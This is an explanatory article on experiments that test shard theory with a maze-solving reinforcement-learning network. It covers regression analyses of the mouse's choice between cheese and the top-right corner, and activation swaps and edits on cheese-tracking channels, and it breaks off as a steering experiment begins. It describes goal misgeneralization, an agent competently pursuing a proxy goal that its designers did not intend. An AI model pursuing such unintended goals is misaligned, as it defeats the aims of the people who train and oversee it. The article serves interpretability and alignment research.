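# Experimental tests of shard theory in maze-solving and game-playing agents

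## What shard theory predicts and the network chosen to test it

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning from reward produces goals. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values. They and others soon applied it to artificial agents. Its central idea is that reward gives a learner a collection of tendencies, or shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard is active in some circumstances and then pushes the learner towards a particular outcome.

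In 2023 Turner and a few collaborators looked for such tendencies in a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results. The network was trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

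### How reward shapes a network

A policy network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an observation, here a picture of the maze, and returns a probability for each possible action. The agent, a mouse, draws an action according to those probabilities, the picture changes, and the cycle repeats. At first the weights are random, and so are the moves. Occasionally the mouse reaches the cheese by chance, and the training program records a reward. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the moves that led to the cheese become more probable when a similar picture appears. Over millions of moves, the mouse learns to solve mazes competently.

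The simplest version of the adjustment fits on one line:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The advantage, A, measures how much better things went after the action than expected. The action becomes more likely in situations like s when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. The maze network learned by a variant of this method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second output of the network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about a fifth in any one round.

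Reward enters this formula only through A, which multiplies a change of weights, and is not one of the network's inputs. Turner argued in 2022 that it is therefore a mistake to assume that a trained agent pursues reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent ends up pursuing whatever those computations were steering towards. He limits the argument to PPO and similar methods, and he has since allowed that language models may be different because they can pick up the idea of reward from text before any reward training begins. A maze network that starts from random weights has no such idea for training to reinforce.

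The formula also contains s, the situation in which each adjustment happens. The adjustment strengthens computations that ran in that situation, and this is how shards form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as a decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, gain strength. After enough such moments, the person has a shard that influences later choices around friends. Several shards can be active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. A child's juice shard favours the kinds of plans that used to end in juice, other shards favour other plans, and the child's choice has to integrate the bids.

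Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory's account of people with psychology and neuroscience and found that its emphasis on context fits what researchers know about conditioning. Bose also found that the theory does not address top-down influences that may make value learning in the brain less local than shards would suggest. A small network that reacts to one picture at a time has no obvious counterpart to those influences, so it is an easier test for the theory than a brain.

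### The claims in testable form

People make poor test subjects for another reason. A person's shards should depend closely on that person's past rewards, and nobody has the record. With an artificial network the experimenter knows what earned reward, how much, and by what rule the training program placed it. Turner has listed what shard theory implies for such agents:

- An agent has several goals, and each becomes active in some contexts.
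- The history of reward shows which goal will be active where. For the mouse, it should matter whether the cheese is near the top-right corner.
- Each goal consists of smaller pieces, which Turner calls subshards, and an experimenter can activate or alter them separately.
- Someone who knows the schedule of rewards can forecast, at least loosely, which goals training will produce.

He also claims that it is more useful to think of agents as having multiple contextual goals than as optimizing for one fixed objective.

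During training, the cheese was near the top-right corner, so a computation that located the cheese and steered the mouse towards it led to reward, as did one that simply steered it up and to the right. Both should have gained strength. The cheese computation gained its strength almost entirely from images with cheese near that corner, so in an unfamiliar maze it should influence the mouse more strongly the nearer the cheese is to the corner. Turner also expected cheese that looks close on the screen to attract the mouse more than cheese that looks far away, even when the number of steps to it is the same.

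The rival expectation is that the network learns a single goal. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope described the choice, for far more capable systems, as one between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A coherent utility optimizer ranks outcomes on one scale and picks the actions that lead to the best one. In the maze, reaching the cheese earns 10 points, and the training algorithm discounts that reward by a factor of 0.999 for each step taken, so cheese 20 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999^20, or about 9.8, and cheese 40 steps away about 9.6. Reaching the corner earns nothing. An agent that maximized the training reward would therefore go to the cheese in every maze, however far away it was. An agent whose single goal was the top-right corner would go there in every maze and eat the cheese only when it happened to be on the way.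 Neither agent would seek out the cheese in some mazes and ignore it in others.

Variable behaviour alone cannot refute the claim that the mouse has one goal, because any fixed behaviour is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives a point for every move the agent would in fact make and nothing for the others. Experiments can still show whether a description with one goal or several is shorter, which better predicts the mouse's moves in mazes that nobody has yet looked at, and whether parts inside the network correspond to the goals in the description.

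### Goal misgeneralization

The maze task comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied a different question: whether an agent could keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah and colleagues; an early version of their paper used "objective robustness failure". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization as behaviour that, under the new conditions, "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible when conditions change.

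A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on a correct reward function, whereas an agent that exploits a flawed one scores highly while doing something its designers dislike.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition. Suppose an observer has recorded a path τ, the sequence of an agent's positions and moves. One explanation is that the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R. The alternative is that it comes from a device, a policy that maps observations to actions without any goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the possible agents or all the possible devices:

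p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The η terms are the prior probabilities of each reward function or device, before the path is observed. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition with simulated paths on a small grid, where it separated two kinds of failure. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that the division into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive.

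Every term in the sum for p_agt assumes one reward function for the whole path, and this is the restriction that matters for shard theory. The observer may be unsure which goal the agent has, but the sum can represent an agent that alternates between two goals only as an agent with one complicated goal. Langosco and colleagues accordingly described each of their misbehaving agents by a single "behavioral objective", which for the maze agent was the upper-right corner.

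They also proposed two conditions for the phenomenon: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a feature that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. Both are weak requirements, and neither guarantees that an agent will learn the proxy. They suggested that an agent is more likely to learn it when it is simpler to learn than the real goal or offers more frequent guidance. "Go up and right" fits this description reasonably well, since it does not require the mouse to recognize cheese.

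### The maze task

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, and range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The generator draws the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects points without forming loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. Unless the cheese lies on the way to the corner or the corner on the way to the cheese, the paths to them start out together and split at a single square, called the decision square, where the mouse must choose between them.

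At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the entire maze. The program surrounds smaller mazes with solid wall to fill the 25-by-25 grid, so the top-right corner of a small maze is nearer the middle of the image than that of a large one. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. The only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

In the original game the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese in the top-right corner, then tested it on mazes with the cheese in random places. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, much as their agent in the platform game CoinRun ran past a coin that was no longer at the end of the level. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents got better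 at finding cheese placed anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised Langosco and colleagues because the proxy was already imperfect in training.

Mini and colleagues describe 15 networks, numbered n = 1 to 15. Network n was trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n by n squares of the maze. Each network trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor.

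### The network

Turner's group focused on the network with n = 5. Its training region covers 4% of a maze of 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 5 by 5 squares or smaller, the region covers the whole maze, so training did not always pair cheese with the far corner.

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes one block of numbers from another. Each output number depends only on a small window of the input, and the layer applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every window position. Sliding one filter across the picture produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and each number in it is called an activation. A channel can work as a map of where something is. For example, if a filter responded to yellow specks, its activations would be high wherever there was a yellow speck and low elsewhere.

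The 15 layers come in three blocks of five, a design known as IMPALA. Each block opens with a convolution and a pooling step, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two residual blocks follow, each computing a correction and adding it to its input. Most experiments that edit the network's internals do so about halfway through its layers, just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. At that point there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Because the maze is 25 by 25, each activation corresponds to a patch a little over one and a half squares wide.

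Information also spreads slowly across the grid in such a network. By the layer just described, a pixel in the top-left corner can influence only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, and a pixel in the middle can influence 100, so activations in one part of the grid mostly reflect that part of the maze. The network combines information from the whole picture only at the end, in a fully connected layer. It then outputs the critic's estimate and the action probabilities. The action probabilities start as 15 numbers because Langosco and colleagues used one design for all their games. Three of these correspond to left, three to right, one each to up and down, and seven to standing still.

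The network has no memory, and it needs none because every picture shows the whole maze. Without memory, any "context" that activates a goal in a test of shard theory must be in the current picture, and the mouse cannot be following a plan it formed ten steps earlier. The lack of memory also lets an experimenter put the mouse on each square in turn, run the network once per square, and read off the probabilities of its moves everywhere in the maze.

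Mini and colleagues chose this network because it misgeneralizes, is large enough to be hard for people to understand, and behaves in ways that are easy to picture as trade-offs between places. Poor training does not explain the misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues had not published a reward curve for the n = 5 network, so Ulisse Mini trained a new network under the same conditions. Its average reward per episode rose quickly to the maximum of 10 and stayed there, so the mouse reached the cheese in practically every training maze. The mouse chooses erratically when the cheese lies outside the training region.

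Because the researchers picked this network for looking interesting, it is useful for studying how several goals might coexist but is poor evidence of how often training produces such a mixture. The 14 sister networks help with the second question, because the group could repeat its behavioural measurements on them.

### The team and its publications

Turner proposed and supervised the project. Mini and Peli Grietzer worked on it as his trainees in the third round of MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI alignment research. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, contributed code and advice, and David Udell helped with the first write-up. Turner has said that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, but that he had not yet worked out how much of the project's success to credit to the theory. That caution is appropriate because he is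 one of the theory's two originators and also designed and supervised the test.

The results first came out as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects four of these posts under Turner's forum name. The first covers predictions for the project, and the other three cover the main findings, a steering experiment with the top-right corner, and the statistics of the mouse's behaviour. According to the paper's announcement, Mrinank Sharma, Austin Meek and Turner then combined the three results posts into one paper and added a few experiments, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants.

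The manuscript by Mini and colleagues was under review for the 2024 edition of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its preprint record lists one version, dated 12 October 2023, with no journal or conference reference. There is no sign of a peer-reviewed version since. The work of Langosco and colleagues, which covers the training of the maze networks, passed review and appeared at the ICML conference in 2022. The claims about what goes on inside the networks rest on a preprint and a set of forum posts. Mini and colleagues did publish their code and data, so other researchers can rerun the experiments on the same network.

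## When the mouse goes to the cheese and when to the corner

The mouse's route shows a preference only in mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. In other mazes, the same moves lead towards both.

Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 random maze seeds between zero and one million. A seed is a number that determines which maze the generator builds. They ran the n = 5 network once in each maze and recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese. They then discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the training region. They applied the second filter because they wanted to study unfamiliar situations and because cheese there is usually only a few steps from the decision square. This left 5,239 runs. An earlier forum write-up gives the same count but mentions only the decision-square filter, so some mazes that resemble training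 may have stayed in.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The other 28.6% ended somewhere else, whether in the corner or not.

### Arrows for every square

A single run is a noisy record, because the mouse might do something different next time. Ulisse Mini proposed a display that avoids this noise. It shows the network's probabilities on every free square s as an arrow with two components:

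x = π(right | s) − π(left | s)

y = π(up | s) − π(down | s)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to standing still. The arrow is then (0.6, −0.04), which is long and points almost exactly right. The team calls the full set of arrows a vector field. Each arrow reduces five probabilities to two numbers, so some information is lost. On a square without a visible arrow, the mouse may stand still or be equally likely to go left and right.

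The picture shows more than a run does because it also covers squares the mouse would seldom visit. In the maze with seed 59,195, for example, the arrows lead from a square only three squares north of the cheese to the top-right corner. In other mazes, the arrows near the cheese point to it and those elsewhere lead up and to the right. A run from the bottom-left start would show only one of these patterns.

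The published pictures don't reliably show how often each pattern occurs. In a footnote to their first forum post, Mini and colleagues call the selection "somewhat slanted". The network goes to the cheese in many test mazes, they write, but they wanted to show it competently pursuing both the cheese and the corner.

### Predicting the choice

After watching videos of the mouse, the team had the impression that its choice depends on how close the decision square, the cheese and the corner are to one another. They turned this impression into eleven numerical features for each maze. Ten are distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5-by-5 region), measured either in a straight line or in steps along the maze path. The eleventh is the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the full 25-by-25 grid.

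They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese from a weighted sum of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A negative weight b on a distance means the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows. The version the researchers used also penalizes the absolute size of the weights, so a feature that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, measured accuracy on the other 20%, and repeated this with new random splits.

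Six features, all involving the cheese, each predicted better on their own than always guessing "cheese", and all six had negative weights. The four distances between the decision square and the corner or its region did slightly worse than the constant guess, as did the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the grid. The table gives Mini and colleagues' results for the six features, and the first three rows show the ones they kept for their main analysis.

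| Feature | Accuracy alone | Weight among all six | Weight among the three kept | Accuracy of the three if this one is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 0.523 (as printed) | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Straight line, cheese to top-right region | 77.5% | 0.282 | – | – |
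| Steps, cheese to top-right region | 73.5% | −0.003 | – | – |
| Steps, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% | 1.142 | – | – |

A regression on the three kept features predicts 82.4% of outcomes correctly, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This cuts the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%, a reduction of about 38%. No method could eliminate all the remaining errors, because the moves are random. If the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese in a particular maze, even the best possible prediction will be wrong 30% of the time.

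Mini and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that the network pursues "context-dependent goals". The regression shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the maze in a regular way, but an agent with one fixed scale of values can also behave like that. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 9.9, can have only one of them, and discounts both by the training factor of 0.999 per step. It would go to the cheese whenever the cheese was at most 10 steps farther away than the corner, and to the corner otherwise. An observer could predict its choices very well from the maze, although no goal inside it would need to switch on or off.

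This two-prize agent would differ from the mouse that shard theory describes in which features affect its choices. The agent's choices depend only on the number of steps to the cheese and to the corner, so straight-line distances should not help predict them once the steps are known. Most of the evidence for telling the two apart therefore comes from the individual features rather than the overall accuracy, and the statistics are weakest for those features.

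### Distances that rise and fall together

Dan Braun, a commenter on the first post, warned the team that the weights of correlated features can mislead and that even their signs may be wrong. The six features overlap heavily. Large mazes tend to have longer distances of every kind, and two squares that are many steps apart are usually far apart in a straight line too. When features carry nearly the same information (multicollinearity), a regression can give one a large negative weight and another a compensating positive weight, and a slightly different sample may reverse the signs. The individual weights are then unreliable, even though the predictions stay good.

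The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature overlaps with the others. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features can account for. A common rule treats values above 4 as a warning. Two of the six features, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner region, have factors of about 108, so the other features account for 99% of the variation in each.

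The three features that the team kept overlap less. The straight-line distance from cheese to corner has a variance inflation factor of only 1.05, so it is almost independent of the other two. The two distances from decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line, have factors of 4.64 and 4.66. Their correlation is 0.886, and the uncertainty in each of their weights is a little over twice what it would be if they were unrelated.

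A statistician the team consulted knew of no rigorous method that would be quick to apply. Peli Grietzer, who did most of the statistics, therefore looked for features that predicted well alone and whose weights kept the same sign when other features were included. He repeated the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and fitted regressions on 200 random subsets of the six features. Mini and colleagues report that only the three features they kept never changed sign.

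The paper's table seems to contradict this. It gives the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese a positive weight, 0.523, although the feature has a negative weight when used alone and among the three. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. The team's earlier forum write-up reports the same regression with a weight of −0.523, and every other weight matches to the last digit. Regressions with four and five features in that write-up give −0.515 and −0.419.

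There is also a smaller discrepancy in the opposite direction. In a comment below their first post, Mini and colleagues reported that the weight on the straight-line distance from cheese to corner changed sign a few times in the random subsets. This is probably harmless, because some subsets must have contained both this distance and its near-duplicate, the distance to the corner region, and either weight can turn positive when both are present.

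Sign stability is a modest test, because a feature can keep its sign merely by standing in for something the regression leaves out, such as a nonlinear effect of another feature it correlates with.

### The feature the team dropped

The first post used four features where the paper uses three. Mini and colleagues fitted the four-feature version on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others, where it was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the constant guess. That is about 46% fewer errors, but the sample and baseline differed, so comparing this figure with the later 38% means little.

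The extra feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region, and its weight was +1.326. The team had expected a negative weight, because a decision square far from the corner looks less like the situations in which cheese was rewarded during training, so the cheese should attract the mouse less there. They wrote that the result confused them and that they suspected a statistical artefact. When used alone in the later analysis, the feature scored 70.8%, slightly worse than the constant guess, and its weight was negative, and the team dropped it.

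One commenter on the first post thought the positive sign was unsurprising, because the farther the mouse has to walk to the corner, the less likely it is to go there and the more likely it is to go to the cheese.

The geometry of the mazes supports the commenter. Without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square. Hence

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(decision square, cheese) + steps(decision square, corner)

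The number of steps from cheese to corner also had a positive weight, 1.142 among the six features and 1.099 when the team added it to the three. If the steps from the decision square to the cheese stay fixed, a longer path from cheese to corner must mean a longer path from the decision square to the corner. Both positive weights therefore indicate that the mouse chooses the cheese more often when the corner is farther away.

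Mini and colleagues interpret the reversed signs as evidence that the remaining variables do not meaningfully influence the mouse's decisions. That inference looks too quick. Adding the number of steps from cheese to corner raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, which is more than the three-feature regression loses when either distance from decision square to cheese is removed. The corner's distance probably does affect the mouse, but this does little to help decide between theories, because both a corner shard that weakens with distance and the two-prize agent would produce the effect.

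### Distance on the screen

Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioural experiment to test whether the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after controlling for the number of steps. The network receives the whole maze as input at every move, so any effect would not come from distant cheese being out of view.

In the first post, the weight on straight-line distance was −0.623, compared with −1.084 for steps, and the team presented the effect of straight-line distance as one of its main findings. Mini and colleagues repeat the claim in the paper's main text, writing that the network's pursuit of goals is "*perceptually activated* by visual proximity to cheese". In the appendix, they are strongly confident in the effect of steps but only suspect that straight-line distance also matters.

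The caution is justified, because dropping the straight-line distance from the three-feature regression lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, or about seven mazes in each validation set of about 1,050. Dropping the number of steps instead lowers it by even less, half a percentage point. The team argues that since steps certainly matter, a similar loss for straight-line distance suggests that it matters too. But both losses would also be small if only one of the features influenced the mouse and the other was a good substitute for it.

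In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, dropping the straight-line distance from the three features did not reduce accuracy, and the team called this its biggest source of doubt about the effect. In the paper's appendix, the team reported only that the conclusions held on another 10,000 mazes. Turner wrote in April 2023, six months before the paper came out, that the main thing he would change about the first post was that he had presented this effect as a headline result.

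Edited mazes separate the two distances better, because an editor can lengthen a path without moving the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes in which the straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner are the same, but the path to the cheese is longer in one. The mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. For these comparisons the team used the probability of the first move towards the cheese. The success rate would be a worse measure, because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to abandon its route. If the mouse had a 2% chance of doing so at each step, it would complete a 10-step path 82% of the time and a 40-step path only 45% of the time, whatever it preferred at the decision square. Edits that change the straight-line distance but keep the number of steps constant are harder to make, and the team describes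 its experience with them as mixed and limited.

The networks with other training regions also fail to give clear support. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for n = 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each network. They left out n = 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. The weights on the other two features, steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner, were negative in all thirteen networks. The weight on straight-line distance from decision square to cheese behaved differently:

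| Networks | Weight on straight-line distance from decision square to cheese |
|---|---|
| n = 3, 11, 12 | 0.000 |
| n = 10, 13 | −0.040, −0.045 |
| n = 14 | +0.150 |
| n = 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 15 | between −0.112 and −0.606 |
| n = 5 | −0.745 |

The effect is absent, negligible or reversed in six of the thirteen networks, and it is largest in the network that the team studied closely. Samples of 550 mazes are small, and the regression weights vary a good deal. For n = 5, the same regression on the full sample gives −0.516, and the steps have a larger weight than the straight-line distance, whereas in the small sample the straight-line distance has the larger weight. Some of the zeros and some of the negative weights may therefore be due to chance. The paper calls its findings "mostly consistent" across networks, which is generous for this finding.

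*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a later study of the same network, found that cheese influences the arrows strongly nearby and hardly at all far away, and counts this as support for the finding about straight-line distance. But the mazes in that study had no walls, so squares farther apart in a straight line were generally also more steps apart, and the result cannot separate the effects of the two distances. The effect Turner singled out remains plausible but unproven for the n = 5 network, and it is not a regular consequence of this kind of training.

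### Cheese near the corner

The strongest influence on the choice is how close the cheese is to the top-right square. This distance alone predicts 77.3% of outcomes. Removing it from the three-feature regression lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, about ten times the loss from removing either of the other two features. It also overlaps little with them, so Braun's objection is weakest here.

Two mazes in the first post illustrate the effect. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to get cheese on the right-hand side. In the other, it passes by cheese two squares from its path, near its start at the bottom left. The cheese it skipped was closer both in steps (two against four) and in a straight line (2 squares against about 2.8), so distance to the cheese alone cannot explain both choices.

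In a comment, Monte MacDiarmid plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the corner, using 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the 5-by-5 training region, and its success declined nonlinearly as the cheese moved away. Few mazes are large enough to have cheese very far from the corner, and the plot's emptiest cell contained 35 mazes. MacDiarmid added that the plot gives no direct evidence of causation. The causal evidence comes from mazes the team edited by hand, where changing the distance between the cheese and the corner raised or lowered the mouse's chance of going to the cheese. The team describes its experience with these edits as extensive but not rigorous.

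Another commenter found the effect surprising, since convolutional layers should respond to cheese the same way wherever it is. Turner replied that, by the same argument, it would be surprising that the mouse goes to the top right at all. Position can affect the mouse's choice through the fully connected layer at the end of the network, which can weight each part of the picture differently.

This result fits shard theory best, since it matches the theory's prediction for a mouse trained with cheese near the corner. The comparison across networks fits the theory less well. A network trained with cheese scattered over a 15-by-15 region was rewarded in a much larger part of the maze, so one would expect the cheese's distance from the corner to matter less to it. Yet its weight on that distance is −1.726, against −1.278 for n = 5 in samples of the same size, and the weights show no downward trend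 in size between the two. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of their weights are unreliable, so this is only a reason for doubt. The comparison would be worth repeating with a larger sample.

### Runs that end in neither place

The team expected at least two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, and at first treated anything else as an exception. One exception was seed 0, the first maze in the numbering, which they used in many of their pictures. In that maze the mouse often goes to the right-hand side and settles well below the top-right 5-by-5 region. Mini and colleagues found the same thing in several other mazes, and shortly before publication they revised their account to say that the agent's goals are "richer" than going to the cheese and going to the top right. In a later version of the post, this passage has the heading "There are more than two shards".

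The observation is a problem for the view that the corner is the mouse's single goal, since a competent maze-solver with that goal would not stop short of it. It also affects the regressions, which sort runs only by whether the mouse reached the cheese. A mouse that stopped halfway up the right-hand side counts the same as one that reached the corner, so the regression weights describe when the mouse fails to get the cheese more than when it prefers the corner.

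It is unclear whether these runs reveal a third shard. The mouse might stop where it does because it has a separate tendency towards some other place, or because its tendency towards the corner is crude, for example a habit of moving right and up that fails in certain corridors. If every unexpected stopping place can count as a new shard, shard theory can fit any behaviour, and the fit is no evidence for it. Adding a shard would be justified if it allowed someone to predict where the mouse stops in new mazes, or if it corresponded to a part of the network that an experimenter could alter separately. The regressions cannot show either, because they cover only a single choice between two paths in each maze.

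## Channels that track the cheese, and moving the mouse by editing them

If the mouse's pursuit of cheese is separate from its pull towards the corner, some part of the network should produce the cheese-seeking, and an experimenter should be able to weaken or redirect that part without disturbing the rest of the mouse's behaviour. Turner's group looked for such a part in a layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network.

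### Finding the channels

To find channels that track the cheese, the team first ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded how the activations at this layer differed. This difference is the cheese vector, which the team also used to steer the mouse. Peli Grietzer then went through the affected channels one by one. He used Ulisse Mini's editor to change the maze by hand and Turner's display to see the activations redrawn after each change.

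Channel 55 looked like it might track the cheese. Its activations were around 0.6 where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. When the cheese moved left, the patch of positive activations moved left too.

Grietzer next set all 256 activations of channel 55 to zero and compared the arrows in dozens of mazes with those of the unmodified network. The mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened slightly but consistently, and he saw no other effect. The team gave no figures for this test. The slight weakening suggests that channel 55 is one of several contributors, since a mouse that relied on it alone would have lost all interest in the cheese.

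Turner and Grietzer therefore inspected all 128 channels and found eleven whose activations visibly tracked the cheese's position: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. These eleven channels contain 2,816 of the layer's 32,768 activations, or about 9%.

Picking channels by eye can include ones that don't matter, because any filter that responds to yellow specks will produce a map that moves with the cheese, whether or not later layers use it. It can also miss channels that matter, if they carry the cheese's position in a way people don't notice, such as small differences spread over many channels. The team needed to test what the rest of the network does with these activations.

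### Swapping in activations from another maze

The hypothesis is that the eleven channels' effect on the mouse's moves depends only on where the cheese is in the image. If so, the maze's layout can influence the mouse only through the other 117 channels.

Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, which they adapted from a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues had introduced in 2022 as causal scrubbing. It works as follows:

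1. Choose a maze in which to study the mouse, and a second maze as a donor.
2. Run the network on the donor maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the first maze as far as the chosen layer, and overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values. Leave the other 117 as they are.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its action probabilities with the original ones.

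Under this hypothesis, the swap should change nothing if the donor's cheese is in the same place in the image, however different the donor's walls are. If the donor's cheese is somewhere else, the mouse should behave as if its own cheese had moved there.

The researchers applied the test at the decision square in 200 mazes. The network's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

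The second figure would have been zero if the hypothesis were exactly right. Mini and his co-authors conclude that the eleven channels also affect behaviour, more weakly, through something other than the cheese's position. The 40% is harder to judge, because moving the cheese need not change the mouse's choice. A mouse heading for the corner will keep going there if the cheese moves from one unattractive spot to another. It would help to know how often moving the real cheese changes the most probable action. If it did so in about half the mazes, 40% would be close to the most that any swap could achieve, and if it did so in nearly all of them, the eleven channels would account for less than half of the effect.

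In the paper's pictures of individual mazes, when the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. When it was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The regressions showed that the mouse treats real cheese in much the same way, so the swapped activations seem to feed into the same later computation that decides whether cheese is worth a detour.

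### A weaker result, and what an average can hide

A second measurement used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the five action probabilities. If the probability of going right falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and that of going up rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.1, or 10%. The team averaged this distance over every free square in the first 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated the measurement with eleven channels picked at random from the other 117.

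| Channels replaced | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position makes a difference for the cheese-tracking channels and practically none for the others. But the first figure, 0.88%, should have been close to zero, and it is higher than the 0.60% for channels that the hypothesis doesn't cover. About 70% of the disturbance from a random donor remains when the donor's cheese is in the right place. Turner found these results a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

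The team's first explanation is that it had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. To check this, it compared channel 55 with one randomly chosen channel, channel 52. Swapping channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with the cheese elsewhere, while for channel 52 both figures were 0.06%. This fits the explanation, though one comparison channel is limited evidence. An unusually large influence would explain why the cheese-tracking channels produced larger changes than random ones, but not why the same-place figure is well above zero, which still suggests that the channels carry some other information.

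The second explanation is that the average can be small even when the mouse's route changes a lot. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and a swap cuts the probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.9 to 0.1 at the decision square but changes nothing elsewhere. The average change is 0.8%, the same as for a swap that shifts the probabilities by 0.8% on every square and hardly affects the route. In the maze with seed 0, a donor with cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by an average of 0.2%. A donor with cheese elsewhere changed them by only 1.3%, yet the mouse visibly lost interest in the cheese and headed for the right-hand side. One commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there, so that changes in dead ends it never visits would count for little.

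The count at the decision squares largely avoids this problem because it covers only the square where a change matters most. There, a donor with cheese elsewhere changed the outcome almost four times as often as one with cheese in the same place. For the average over all squares, the ratio is only 1.4. The decision squares are therefore better evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, although the researchers reported the random-channel control only for the average.

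### Moving the mouse with one number

Resampling replaces thousands of activations with values from a real maze. Turner guessed that a much smaller edit, moving the positive patch in channel 55 by hand, would be enough to move the mouse.

The edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, leaves the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged, and lets the network finish its computation. The experimenter repeats this at every step of the mouse's walk. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

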